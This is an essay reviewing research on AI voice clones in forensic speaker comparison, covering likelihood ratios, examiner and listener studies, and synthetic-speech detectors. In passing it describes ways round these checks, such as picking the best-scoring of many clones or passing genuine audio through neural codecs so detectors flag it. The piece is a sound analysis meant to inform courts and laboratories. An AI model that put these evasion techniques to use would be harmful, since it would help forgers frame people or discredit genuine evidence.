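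| 1 : 10 : 5 | 28% | 8% | 64% |

The voice evidence is identical in every row. If cloning is far-fetched, ignoring it puts the jurors' estimate off by three percentage points. But the same evidence leaves it more likely than not that the suspect didn't make the call if cloning is a serious possibility.

The findings give a likelihood ratio of only 2.2 (33/15) for the suspect over the clone. On the scale that the Forensic Science Regulator uses in England and Wales, a ratio of that size means that the findings do not help. Better speaker recognition would not change this. If a system made the findings a thousand times less probable for any other man, the suspect's 57 per cent would rise to 69 per cent and no further, because the system would rule out the other men without making the clone any less probable.

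An examiner cannot give a single likelihood ratio for "the suspect spoke" against "he did not" without deciding how likely cloning was compared with a call from another man, because "he did not" now covers both. With the weights in the table, that ratio would be about 29 if cloning has a weight of 0.1, about 15 if the weight is 1, and about 6 if it is 5. An examiner who has tested clones can instead report two ratios, 33 against another man and 2.2 against a clone.

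Whoever decides the case should set the prior weights. In a talk on forensic speaker recognition, Daniel Ramos describes the LR as information that goes into the decision of a judge or jury. A phonetician has no special knowledge of the other facts, such as whether a business rival bears a grudge. Even a complete national count of cloned voicemails would help little, because the weights depend on who had recordings of the suspect, who wanted him in trouble and which phone made the call.

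But an examiner who leaves cloning out has still given it a weight of zero on the jury's behalf. In most cases zero is close enough. Where the defence has some evidence of cloning, the examiner could show the court a table like the one above, without recommending a row, so that jurors can see what each starting point implies. English judges have resisted formulas outside DNA evidence and might not welcome the table, but they could still let the examiner explain in words that the comparison was between people and did not account for cloning.

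### How comparison software scores clones

In *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, Univaso and San Segundo (2025) tested FORENSIA, an automatic system that the forensic laboratories of Argentina's Supreme Court and National Gendarmerie already use. It is based on i-vectors, a forerunner of the x-vector. The researchers gave it 12 genuine and 12 cloned recordings of 12 English-speaking public figures. The equal error rate (EER) was 6 per cent when both recordings in a pair were genuine, and 20 per cent when one or both were clones. Pairs of two clones should not occur in casework, where the examiner controls the known recording.

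Univaso and San Segundo reasonably conclude that cloning substantially degrades the system's performance, but they do not explain whether they counted a clone paired with its own target as a match. If they did, about four in five clones passed as the person they copied. If they counted it as a mismatch, only about one in five passed, and the threshold that rejected the rest also rejected a fifth of the genuine pairs. Either result would concern a laboratory, though with 12 speakers both would be rough estimates.

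Newer software is not obviously safer. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes attacks with three cloning systems on a speaker-verification model that wrongly accepts a human impostor only once in 10,000 attempts. Many clones got past it. With each cloning system, the clones' average similarity to the target was above 0.55, while two genuine recordings of one person usually score between 0.6 and 0.8. The clones' scores were a little low, but not low enough for the model to reject them reliably, so its error rate for human impostors was no guide to how often it would accept a clone. Yang and colleagues would limit claims about identity to conditions under which someone has tested the system, and they count synthetic speech as one of those conditions.

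The clinical study *The tongue may not move, but the voice will* gives cleaner evidence of what clones preserve, because everyone involved wanted a faithful copy. Researchers cloned patients' voices before a *glossectomy*, surgery that would remove much of the tongue, and measured similarity with three embedding networks. The clones generally scored about as high against a patient's real speech as the patient's own recordings scored against one another, and higher than other patients' recordings did.

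The clones matched the patients less closely on some ordinary measurements. One patient's average pitch was 163 hertz and the clone's was 126, an obvious difference to any listener, yet the clone's similarity score on one of the networks was almost exactly the group average. Another patient's clone was within 5 hertz of the right pitch but had the lowest score on that network. The score evidently measures something other than pitch. This is unsurprising, because these systems start from the broad shape of the spectrum, which pitch barely affects.

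The closest test to current casework is small and preliminary. Linda Gerlach, Amaia Sagasti and Anil Alexander of Oxford Wave Research, which makes the VOCALISE comparison software, cloned seven speakers of British English with Qwen3-TTS. They used one recording of each speaker and had the clones repeat the words of the speakers' other recordings. Their abstract is in the conference book of the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics (IAFPA, 2026). For the speaker whose results they illustrate, VOCALISE gave much the same scores to real recordings and to clones. The long-term formants, meaning the spread of formant frequencies over a whole recording, also overlapped heavily, so measuring them by hand would have done little to help an examiner tell the two apart. The company also sells a deepfake detector, which gives it an interest in the finding, but the finding is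 easier to believe because it reflects badly on the company's main product.

### Two examiners and twenty Czech recordings

Most examiners do not rely on software alone, and a trained person might notice a clone that the software misses. Only one study has tested this. Its participants included two of the only three people in the Czech Republic who routinely compared voices for criminal cases at the time.

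Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, prepared five four-sentence recordings for each of nine English-speaking and four Czech public figures. One was genuine, two were full spoofs, in which all four sentences were synthetic, and two were partial spoofs, in which a cloned sentence replaced one sentence of a genuine recording. The researchers made one spoof of each kind with YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, and the other with ElevenLabs, a commercial service they used in 2024. They gave each system about three minutes of the target's speech.

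In the first task, the examiners listened through headphones, without their software or a known recording, and marked each sentence as genuine or synthetic. In the full spoofs, they caught 94 per cent of the YourTTS sentences in English and 84 per cent in Czech, but only 65 and 63 per cent of the ElevenLabs sentences. The examiners do their casework in Czech, so listening in a foreign language cannot fully explain the drop. Each ElevenLabs partial spoof contained one synthetic sentence. They caught 7 of 18 of these in English, a lower rate than in the full spoofs, and 5 of 8 in Czech.

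The averages don't show that Examiners A and B made opposite errors on the Czech recordings. Examiner A correctly identified all 16 genuine sentences in the untouched recordings but only 4 of the 16 cloned sentences in the ElevenLabs full spoofs. Examiner B identified all 16 of those cloned sentences but also called 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic.

Each examiner's more common answer is very weak evidence. B said "synthetic" for 16 clones and 11 genuine sentences, so that answer was about 1.5 times as frequent for a clone as for a genuine sentence. A said "genuine" for 16 genuine sentences and 12 clones, a ratio of about 1.3. Their rarer answers look like much stronger evidence, since A never called one of these genuine sentences synthetic and B never called one of these clones genuine, but 16 sentences from four speakers are too few to confirm this. The examiners did report low certainty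 for 44 of their 46 errors on the Czech recordings, and high certainty for none. They clearly outperformed 82 lay listeners only on the English ElevenLabs full spoofs.

Examiner A then worked through the 20 Czech recordings as if they were real cases, comparing each with a genuine recording of the same person from another video. The examiner listened, measured pitch, ran software that compares x-vectors and produces an LR, noted anything odd, and wrote a conclusion. Examiner A knew that some recordings were wholly or partly synthetic and had instructions to consider this. The researchers counted a recording as flagged if the conclusion leaned towards synthesis at all, even in a phrase such as "synthesis or channel effect".

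| Recordings (four of each) | LRs for same speaker | Flagged as possibly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 to 388 | 0 |
| YourTTS, full spoof | 0.00000009 to 0.97 | 4 |
| YourTTS, partial spoof | One was 215 | 4 |
| ElevenLabs, full spoof | 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7 | 2 |
| ElevenLabs, partial spoof | 6.6 to 85.7 | 1 |

The examiner missed the ElevenLabs full spoofs with LRs of 14.9 and 32.7. One genuine recording had an LR of only 3.1, so a court relying on the LRs would have had better reason to attribute those two clones to the speakers they imitated than to attribute that recording to its actual speaker.

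In the 32.7 case, the speaker's average pitch was noticeably higher in the clone, at 114 hertz compared with about 88 in the known recording, a difference of more than four semitones. But people's pitch also rises when they are excited or talking over noise, so an examiner who treated every such rise as suspicious would often wrongly suspect real speakers.

These results come from two examiners and four Czech speakers, whom the researchers chose because enough of their speech was available. Only one examiner did the casework. The other, Examiner B, might have flagged nearly all of the same 20 cases. Malinka and colleagues did not check the calibration of the comparison software, so its 32.7 may be too high or too low. They present the study as proof that the failure can occur, without estimating how often, and the data support no more than that.

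Some of the conditions probably made the task easier than real work. Nobody tells an examiner in a routine case that the recording may be synthetic. The researchers had also removed background noise from the recordings, while a voicemail usually has worse audio. The ElevenLabs clones dated from 2024. But the length of the speech samples may have made the task harder, because a forger rarely has three clean minutes of a private person's speech.

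### One false sentence among true ones

Partial spoofs cause a different problem. If a rival turns a harmless message into a threat by changing two words, the suspect still spoke most of it. A high likelihood ratio for the recording as a whole is then correct, but it does not show that the suspect spoke the two changed words.

An x-vector pools information from the whole recording, which dilutes the effect of a short insertion. In simplified terms, each stretch of speech has a position, and the system works with the average. If a synthetic sentence makes up a quarter of the recording, the average moves only a quarter of the distance from the speaker's usual position to that sentence's position. One changed word in a minute of speech would hardly move it.

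The Czech results are consistent with this. No YourTTS full spoof had a likelihood ratio above 0.97, but a partial spoof from the same program, with three genuine sentences around the synthetic one, reached 215. All four ElevenLabs partial spoofs fell within the range of the genuine recordings. The examiner noted a suspicious passage in five of the eight partial spoofs and flagged only those five.

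Comparing each sentence separately, which the examiner's usual procedure did not include, is a limited remedy because voice comparison is already unreliable with a few seconds of speech, and a single altered word lasts perhaps half a second. So the examiner can get a reliable LR for the whole message but not for the words that matter. It helps if the defence says exactly which words are false, rather than only "I never said that", because the examiner can then concentrate on those words and the joins around them.

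### Clones that differ from their targets

One could object that the argument assumes perfect copies, whereas real clones differ measurably from the people they imitate. There is good evidence for this objection, since all four YourTTS full spoofs had LRs below 1, as did one from ElevenLabs. For clones like these, the 15 in the worked example would fall below 1, and the third explanation would almost disappear.

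Roegner, Werner and Braun (2026), in *Can Spoofed Voices Compromise an ASR system?* (ASR here means automatic speaker recognition), found something similar with newer programs. They recorded one German man over three days and made 60 clones of his voice, half with ElevenLabs and half with the open-source program Zonos. They then compared each clone with his remaining genuine recordings in Voice Inspector, a forensic tool from Phonexia. In one-to-one comparisons of recordings, the tool rejected every ElevenLabs clone and 90 per cent of the Zonos clones.

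When the researchers combined the man's four genuine recordings into one set of known material, the tool rejected far fewer clones: half of those from ElevenLabs and none from Zonos. Examiners generally want more known speech because it gives a fuller picture of how a person's voice varies, but with this man, that usually good practice let more clones pass. He is only one speaker, and the researchers do not establish why it happened, but the experiment makes it hard to rely on a rejection rate without knowing how the examiner set up the comparison.

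Phoneticians may have more success than software in telling a clone from the real speaker. In another of the IAFPA abstracts, Ben Gibb-Reid, Jessica Wormald and Vincent Hughes cloned 16 speakers with ElevenLabs and examined their vowels and "r" sounds. Yorkshire speakers use the same vowel in "trap" and "bath", but their clones used two different vowels, as in southern English, when the program generated speech from text. Voice conversion did worse, because much of the pronunciation came from the man who supplied the speech. Someone who knows the accent could notice these differences. The method would be less useful for a suspect whose accent is close to standard southern English, and a careful forger using voice conversion would look for a source speaker with the right accent.

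Some clones fail to pass as the same speaker, and a laboratory that ignored this would overstate the problem. I would still not give this objection much weight, because of the material examiners receive.

The forger chooses which clone to send. Roegner and colleagues noticed that two clones made from identical material could produce opposite results in the tool. Anyone with a laptop can generate thirty versions of a threat, score them with free speaker-recognition software and send the best. An average rejection rate describes clones that researchers tested without selecting the best ones, but the shopkeeper's voicemail would be the highest-scoring of many attempts.

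A low LR also points to the wrong explanation when the recording is a clone. An LR of 0.00000009 overwhelmingly supports a different speaker, but a text-to-speech clone has no speaker. The result helps the suspect here, but the police may look for another man with a similar voice. Even when the clone is poor, the analysis has to treat the same speaker, a different speaker and a clone as separate explanations.

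The YourTTS partial spoof had an LR of 215, but the examiner heard something wrong between the 13th and 17th seconds, and rightly set the number aside and flagged the recording. Recordings will often contain evidence of synthesis that the LR does not reflect. This is consistent with the argument, which is only that a high LR cannot *by itself* separate the suspect from his clone. *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* (2025) likewise concludes that detecting deepfakes needs methods distinct from those of traditional voice comparison.

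Overriding the LR by ear is also risky, because nobody knows how often examiners who do so are right. A dropped packet on a mobile network can produce an odd noise in a genuine recording too. Examiner A overrode the LR correctly in this case, but an examiner with B's habits would have overridden good evidence from genuine recordings. Malinka and colleagues recommend that laboratories report the LR for the speaker separately from a conclusion about the recording's origin, and call the origin inconclusive if they have no validated way to test it.

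### Whose voice does a clone copy?

In some cases, both sides agree that a machine made the recording but disagree about whose voice it imitates. For example, a voice actor may believe that a company has copied her voice. A high score on the usual voice comparison does not prove that hers was the voice copied.

Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested that idea on recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. Kato built a reference embedding for each of the about 1,100 actors who belong to agencies, then compared clones with all of them. The test attributed a clone to the closest-matching actor if the score exceeded a threshold set on real recordings. Kato ran it with two embedding networks, one trained mainly on English-speaking celebrities and one on Japanese voice actors. The clones in the table come from Seed-VC, a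 voice-conversion program.

| Test | General network | Network trained on voice actors |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of a listed actor: score for that actor reaches the threshold | 68% | 82% |
| Clone of a listed actor: test names somebody else | 19% | 1.5% |
| Clone of a person not on the list: test names a listed actor | 54% | 14% |
| Real speech of a person not on the list: test names a listed actor | 49% | 17.5% |

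The general network matched more than half of the clones of unlisted people to an innocent actor. It did the same almost as often with real speech from those people, so cloning is not the main cause of the false matches. The network places trained voices close together, and each actor performs many styles, from narration to cartoon characters, so each actor's recordings cover a wide area that overlaps with those of nearby actors.

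A stricter threshold produces fewer wrong names but misses more speakers. With one, Kato cut the general network's wrong names from 19 per cent to 0.3 per cent, but the network then recognised only 14 per cent of the cloned actors instead of 68. The specialised network still recognised 57 per cent, with no wrong names. A laboratory that takes on such a case with whatever software it has would do well to find out what speech the network was trained on.

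The clones that scored too low still carried the actor's identity. Clones of the same actor clustered tightly together, but slightly apart from that actor's real recordings, so a threshold based on real speech failed to match some of them to the actor. This also qualifies the second premise of the argument about LRs, because even a faithful clone may differ slightly from the real voice. The difference varied between cloning programs, so an examiner could not correct for it without knowing which program the forger used.

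Kato also made 60 voices from written descriptions, with no target speaker. The general network matched 17 per cent of them to a real actor and the specialised network 12 per cent. The two networks never agreed on a voice, which suggests coincidence more than copying, though Kato cannot rule out that the generator had trained on some of the actors. A machine-made voice can therefore resemble a person nobody meant to imitate. An examiner who wants to say that a recording is a clone of one actor needs to consider how well it would match that actor if it copied somebody else, or nobody. This is a question of typicality, and the relevant population is now other machine-made voices.

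Voice actors are an extreme case, and Kato notes that no court or platform uses this exact procedure. The shopkeeper's dispute involves one named suspect, so the examiner would compare that person's voice directly instead of searching a list of 1,100. The numbers would matter more if the police ran a synthetic threat through a voice database and arrested the nearest match.

A forensic laboratory interviewed by the Beijing newspaper 新京报 says it is difficult with present technology to show through acoustic analysis that an AI voice derives from a particular actor (*声音鉴定专家：想证明AI语音源自某演员，仅凭声学分析难下结论*, 2026). It says the claimant would usually need other evidence, such as the model's training data or development records, and advises people who want to prove the point by sound alone not to spend money on an examination.

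## Whether listeners can tell a clone from a person

Most people who identify a recorded voice are relatives, colleagues or victims, with no training and no software. In the shopkeeper's case, a former business partner of the suspect might hear the voicemail and tell the police, "That's him. I'd know that voice anywhere." He is judging both that the voice is the suspect's and that a human being was speaking, though he may not notice that he is making the second judgement. Listening experiments can test the two judgements separately.

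### The same clones in two tests

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both judgements on the same set of voices. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from each person's answers to only two prompts, then had the clones repeat what the speakers had said in other recordings.

In the identity test, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some clips were synthetic. To make the different-speaker pairs hard, the researchers matched each speaker with the person whose embedding was closest. When both clips were genuine and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same person" every time. The median listener gave that answer for 83 per cent of pairs in which one clip was a clone of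 the speaker in the other, and for 11 per cent of pairs from two similar-sounding people.

By these medians, a listener says "same person" about nine times as often for the real speaker as for someone with a similar voice, but only 1.2 times as often as for a clone. Listeners did hear some difference, since 59 per cent accepted every genuine same-speaker pair but only 27 per cent accepted every pair with a clone.

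In the naturalness test, another 300 people heard two examples each of real and AI-generated speech, then judged clips one at a time as real or AI-generated. They were right about 67 per cent of the genuine clips and 61 per cent of the clones, where guessing would give 50. They therefore answered "AI-generated" for 61 per cent of clones and 33 per cent of real voices, a ratio of less than two to one, so that answer is very weak evidence that a voice is cloned.

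The clips averaged about five seconds, and some lasted almost a minute. Listeners judged longer clips more accurately, and spontaneous speech more accurately than sentences read aloud. Because the spontaneous answers also tended to be longer, the researchers ran a follow-up with 30 new listeners to separate the two effects. Median accuracy was 57 per cent for read sentences, 77 per cent for spontaneous speech and 83 per cent for clips that mixed the two. But when the analysis included both length and speaking style, neither effect was statistically significant.

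In the identity test, listeners answered "same person" more often when the clips were longer. The analysis pooled genuine pairs with clone pairs, so it does not show whether longer clones were more convincing. Still, a longer voicemail might not keep a witness from being fooled by a clone if he is considering only whose voice it is, not whether it is real.

Many listeners said they had relied on breathing or background noise, but noise levels had no significant effect on accuracy. Every listener classified six of the recordings correctly. All six were genuine and had audible mouth clicks, background noise and many instances of "um" and "ah". A forger can add some of these cues by typing "um" into the script and mixing in traffic noise.

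### Older fakes and newer ones

Listeners in some earlier studies did better. In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people tested on one English and one Mandarin voice caught 73 per cent of the fakes. Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 studies with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5 per cent, barely better than guessing. Malinka and colleagues use that figure as a baseline for listeners, but it averages over several media, including images and video. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis found 62 per cent accuracy for audio alone, the highest for any medium.

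How often listeners catch a cloned voice varies with the program that made it. Müller and Choong ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 old and new synthesis systems. Players caught 71 per cent of the fakes overall. They caught about 75 per cent of those from an older family of systems, but only 61 per cent of those from commercial services.

Players caught 73 per cent of the fakes in the first version of the game, in 2021, and that rate has hardly changed since. But they now accept only 64 per cent of the genuine clips as real, down from 73. Müller and Choong think people have become more suspicious of real speech. That is plausible, but two of the three collections that supplied the genuine clips came out after 2021, and those clips may be harder to judge.

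Better synthesis made a larger difference in *Tracking the trend in how speech synthesizers deceive people* (Šalko and colleagues, 2026). Its 82 untrained listeners heard the English recordings that the two Czech examiners also judged. Malinka and colleagues quote the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of fakes a listener catches with the share of "synthetic" answers that are correct. For full spoofs, the score fell from 0.92 with YourTTS, the 2022 program, to 0.48 with ElevenLabs.

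An F1 score is not a percentage of correct answers, but in this case it converts into one. When every sentence in a recording is synthetic, the answer "synthetic" is always right, so

F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

where r is the share of sentences the listener catches. If Šalko and colleagues scored each type of recording separately, as Malinka and colleagues did for the examiners, their listeners caught about 85 per cent of the YourTTS sentences and 32 per cent of the ElevenLabs ones. A rate of 32 per cent is worse than a coin toss, but it does not mean that people were guessing. They took most of these clones for genuine speech, as they may well have done with the real recordings. With partial spoofs, where one sentence in four was synthetic, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.29.

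In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 British listeners judged 40 real voices and ElevenLabs clones of the same 40 people. They called 62 per cent of the real voices and 58 per cent of the clones human, according to Live Science's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*. These figures are so close that a listener's judgement that a voice is human is almost no evidence that it is. The researchers had cut the breaths out of all the recordings, which removed a possible clue. They had also regenerated any clone with an obvious fault, as a careful forger would.

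Some recent results are much better. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), an in-person study of 80 people with different levels of hearing, both hard-of-hearing and hearing participants scored around 90 per cent on fakes in which only the sound was false. However, these fakes were audiovisual, so participants could watch the speaker's lips for clues, which they couldn't do with a voicemail.

A clone is probably harder to tell from a person in a voicemail than in most of these tests. Barrington and colleagues played their clips at 44 kilohertz and Lavan and colleagues at 22, both well above telephone quality. A telephone line removes some of the detail that might distinguish a clone from a person.

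### Practice and warnings

Practice helps a little. Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after every clip, and their accuracy was 67 per cent in the first five rounds and 71 per cent among those who had played more than 15 rounds. Part of the gain may come from weaker players giving up. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20 rounds. A juror who hears one disputed recording gets no feedback.

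Evidence on whether training helps listeners detect fakes is mixed. Mai and colleagues found that hearing examples of fakes made little difference. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 listening studies, including one in which training sessions helped.

Warnings make people more suspicious, but not necessarily more accurate. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), an American study of cloning attacks, listeners doubted clones more when the survey mentioned fake speech. If warnings also make people doubt genuine speech, as seems to have happened with Müller and Choong's players, warning jurors could protect a defendant from a clone but could also lead them to reject a real recording of a different defendant.

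### When the listener knows the speaker

The business partner could reply that these experiments have little to do with him, because he worked with the suspect for ten years and most participants judged strangers' voices. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) adds that most such studies use short clips without context. People are also very good at recognising familiar human voices.

An experiment in *Hello, It's Me* supports him. Two hundred Americans heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers made the clones from 30 seconds of speech with a publicly available program. The table shows the results alongside the medians from Barrington and colleagues' identity test.

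| Voices | "Same person" for two genuine clips | "Same person" for a genuine clip and a clone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, 2021 | 91% | 17% | 5 |
| Donald Trump and Michelle Obama, 2021 | 76% | 4% | 19 |
| Strangers, 2025 | 100% | 83% | 1.2 |

In 2021, familiarity made a large difference. A "same person" answer from a listener who knew the voice was fairly strong evidence that it was not a clone. For strangers' voices, the ratio fell from 5 to 1.2 over the next four years. The tests were not identical, since listeners in 2021 could also answer "not sure", but better clones are the most likely cause of most of the fall. A court needs the figure for familiar voices and current clones, which the table does not include.

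The closest available evidence suggests that listeners often fail to recognise a clone. In one study reviewed by Gohsen and colleagues, Barnekow and colleagues cloned the voice of a university professor whom the participants knew, and the participants recognised it as a clone in only 37 per cent of cases. Accuracy was between 60 and 80 per cent in five of the other reviewed studies. Barnekow's participants had five possible answers, including "no idea", so their result is not strictly comparable with a 50 per cent chance level or with the other studies.

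Friends hear things in a voice that strangers miss. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's. They rated the clones below the recordings, or about equal to them, on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, and gave higher ratings to clones that sounded closer to the original. People who knew neither voice tended to rate the clones above the recordings. The study did not test whether friends could identify a clone, and someone who notices that a friend's voice sounds slightly wrong may think the friend has a cold.

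People may not consider that a voice could be cloned unless they have been asked to listen for fakes. *Hello, It's Me* also describes Zoom interviews with 14 computer science students, in which one of the two interviewers spoke only through clips of a clone of their own voice. Half of the students were at least slightly familiar with that interviewer's voice, including two who knew it very or extremely well. None of the 14 showed any suspicion, and they did everything the interviewer asked through the clone, including visiting a website.

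*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) staged scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a cloned voice and a number the recipient trusted, and found the combination highly persuasive. The study was small, and the trusted number or the ordinary setting would also have reassured people. Context can also influence a witness, who often hears a recording after a detective has told him whose phone the police are interested in.

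Listeners seem more likely to miss a cloned voice because they don't suspect one than because they are distracted. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge whether newsreaders' voices were real or cloned, and a light memory task did not generally make them worse at it. These participants knew that some of the voices were fake.

### Judges, lawyers and confidence

Wang, Cerrone and Sevier tested whether 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, could tell authentic from synthetic material in a set of 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, participants did slightly worse than chance overall and no better than chance on audio, where they accepted synthetic clips too readily. Participants with legal training did no better than the others.

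If the clips were split equally among the four media, each person judged only seven audio clips. A different seven could have produced a better score, because Müller and Choong's results show that accuracy depends heavily on the program that generated a clip. The findings on confidence are harder to attribute to the choice of clips. Participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Their confidence fell after the task, but how far it fell had little to do with how well each person performed.

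Cross-examination often focuses on how sure a witness is, and jurors tend to find a sure witness convincing. This experiment suggests that a person's certainty is a poor guide to whether they have correctly told a real voice from a synthetic one. It did not test people on voices they knew well, so the partner's certainty could be a better guide than a juror's, but nobody has shown that it is.

### What "I know that voice" is evidence of

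If the business partner is sincere, his statement is good evidence that the voicemail sounds like the suspect. It is also evidence that the voice isn't another man's, and he can probably rule out other men better than a stranger could.

Suppose jurors begin by thinking that the suspect and one similar-sounding man are equally likely to have left the message. If a listener says "that's him", the likelihood ratio of nine from Barrington and colleagues' listeners raises the probability that it was the suspect from 50 to 90 per cent. If the alternative is a clone, the ratio of 1.2 raises it from 50 to about 55 per cent. A listener who knows the suspect well may do better than 1.2, but how much better is unknown.

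He may also have recognised more than the voice, such as a private nickname or a mention of an unpaid debt. These details can be strong evidence, but they point to anyone who knew them, possibly including a business rival. If the call was live rather than a voicemail, he could have asked unexpected questions. Barrington and colleagues suggest open-ended ones, which would expose a clone limited to a prepared script but not a rival answering in real time through voice conversion.

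A suspect's partner who says "That isn't him" could be more useful than one who recognises the voice, particularly if the partner can say why. In a 2021 experiment, listeners rejected 80 per cent of the clones of famous voices and only 7 per cent of the genuine pairs. Current clones would give the partner less to notice, and a bad line or a sore throat could make the suspect's real voice sound wrong. But if the partner says that the suspect never pronounces "bath" that way, an examiner can check the claim against other recordings.

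## Synthetic-speech detectors as forensic evidence

A good clone can pass a voice comparison and fool a listener, so a lawyer who suspects one will probably turn to a synthetic-speech detector, which is software that scores how likely a single recording is to contain machine-made speech. Suppose the suspect's lawyer uploads the shopkeeper's voicemail to a commercial detector and gets back "87 per cent AI-generated". The detector bases this score only on the sound, so it isn't the probability that the message is a clone, which also depends on facts about the rival, the suspect's phone records and how often people fake voicemails. The score helps a court only if somebody has measured how often the detector gives such a score to clones and to real people, on recordings like this one.

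### How engineers train a detector

King (2026) explains in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that detectors have two parts. The first turns the sound into numbers, called features, and the second, the classifier, turns the features into a score. Engineers collect and label genuine and fake recordings, then adjust the classifier until the fakes score high and the genuine recordings score low. They then test it on recordings that were not used in training.

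Some features come from formulas that engineers wrote by hand, often for other purposes such as speech recognition. Many newer detectors take their features from a large neural network trained on a huge amount of unlabelled speech. One such network, XLS-R, covers 128 languages and has more than two billion parameters (Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection*). Detectors built on it perform better on unfamiliar fakes than earlier designs did. King thinks the hand-written formulas remain useful because they describe genuine speech and so do not fit any one kind of fake too closely. The best entries in recent competitions combined several sets of features or several classifiers.

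In training, a detector learns to use whatever differences separate the genuine recordings from the synthetic ones, and these may be accidents of how researchers assembled the two sets. In the 2019 and 2021 collections from ASVspoof, the main series of public tests, genuine recordings tended to have longer silences at the start and end, so a detector could do well by measuring silence. Cuccovillo and colleagues cite studies in which detectors lost much of their accuracy once researchers cut the silences out, or relied on background noise. A voicemail system that trims the pause before the first word could therefore change a detector's score for the same speech.

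Other cues do come from synthesis. The neural network that usually produces a clone's final sound wave leaves faint traces, many at high frequencies. Cuccovillo and colleagues argue that most detectors respond mainly to these traces and hardly at all to oddities in the speech itself. Some new codecs, the software that compresses sound for calls and storage, use the same kind of network. A real person's call can therefore carry the same traces, and a detector that relies on them may mistake it for a clone.

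To measure the effect, Cuccovillo and colleagues passed the genuine recordings from the 2019 ASVspoof test through several neural codecs and ran recent detectors on them. Performance fell significantly with every codec but one. If a phone company adopted such a codec, a detector that had worked well could start flagging its customers' genuine speech as synthetic. Anyone who wanted to discredit a genuine recording could also easily get it flagged by passing it through a codec. The researchers recommend training detectors on genuine speech that has passed through neural codecs, labeled "natural", so that codec traces no longer distinguish synthetic speech from genuine speech.

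### Results on unfamiliar fakes

The latest public test, ASVspoof 5, is much harder than its predecessors. Wang (2026) describes a database with fakes from 32 algorithms and about 2,000 speakers recorded in varied conditions, whereas earlier editions had about 100 speakers and studio-quality sound. Teams could train on eight of the algorithms and check their progress on another eight, according to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025). The final evaluation used the other 16, some of them designed to mislead detectors, and included many recordings that had been passed through codecs.

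*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reviews a detection challenge entered by 53 teams. Many did well, but performance fell on fakes designed to mislead and on audio that had been through a neural codec. *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) describes one of the entries and reports its equal error rate (EER), the rate at which a detector is as likely to miss a clone as to flag genuine speech. One version of the detector had an EER of 0.34 per cent on the development recordings, which teams could use while building their systems, and 4.75 per cent in the evaluation. Another version had an EER of 1.82 per cent in development and 4.17 per cent in the evaluation. A laboratory that chose between them by their development figures would have picked the version that did worse in the evaluation.

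An average error rate can also hide poor performance under the conditions that matter in a case. The system in *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) had an EER of 5.02 per cent overall and 1.17 per cent on clean audio, but 16.10 per cent on fakes from one algorithm. It performed much worse with some codecs, including one with a telephone-like sampling rate, so the clean-audio figure is irrelevant to the shopkeeper's voicemail.

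Fakes in circulation are even harder to detect. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that users of social media and a free checking service had flagged as possibly fake. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine clip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC of free audio detectors was 48 per cent lower on these recordings than on the tests their developers had used. Commercial products did better, but not as well as the human analysts who checked each item's source. No commercial product reached 90 per cent accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

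Even that result may overstate the accuracy of the commercial detectors. When Chandra and colleagues could not trace a clip to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. The test could therefore exclude clones that those detectors missed.

Free detectors now perform poorly. In November 2026 Neural Defend, which sells a rival product, reported that nine of 11 downloadable detectors scored between 48 and 63 per cent on an independent leaderboard, where guessing would give about 50, and that one of them labelled every clip fake (*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, 2026). The company has an interest in that comparison, but its explanation is plausible: most free detectors were trained on the 2019 ASVspoof collection, whose fakes were made with programs from 2018 or earlier.

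Detectors can fail on kinds of fake speech they were not trained on. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) found that detectors failed on a program that generates a voice from a photograph of a face. Retraining them on examples helped, but afterwards they often did worse on other unfamiliar methods. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* tested a detector that was nearly perfect on familiar fakes. Its error rate was about 30 times as high on speech from eight newer programs, and it also lost accuracy when the fakes were in a different language.

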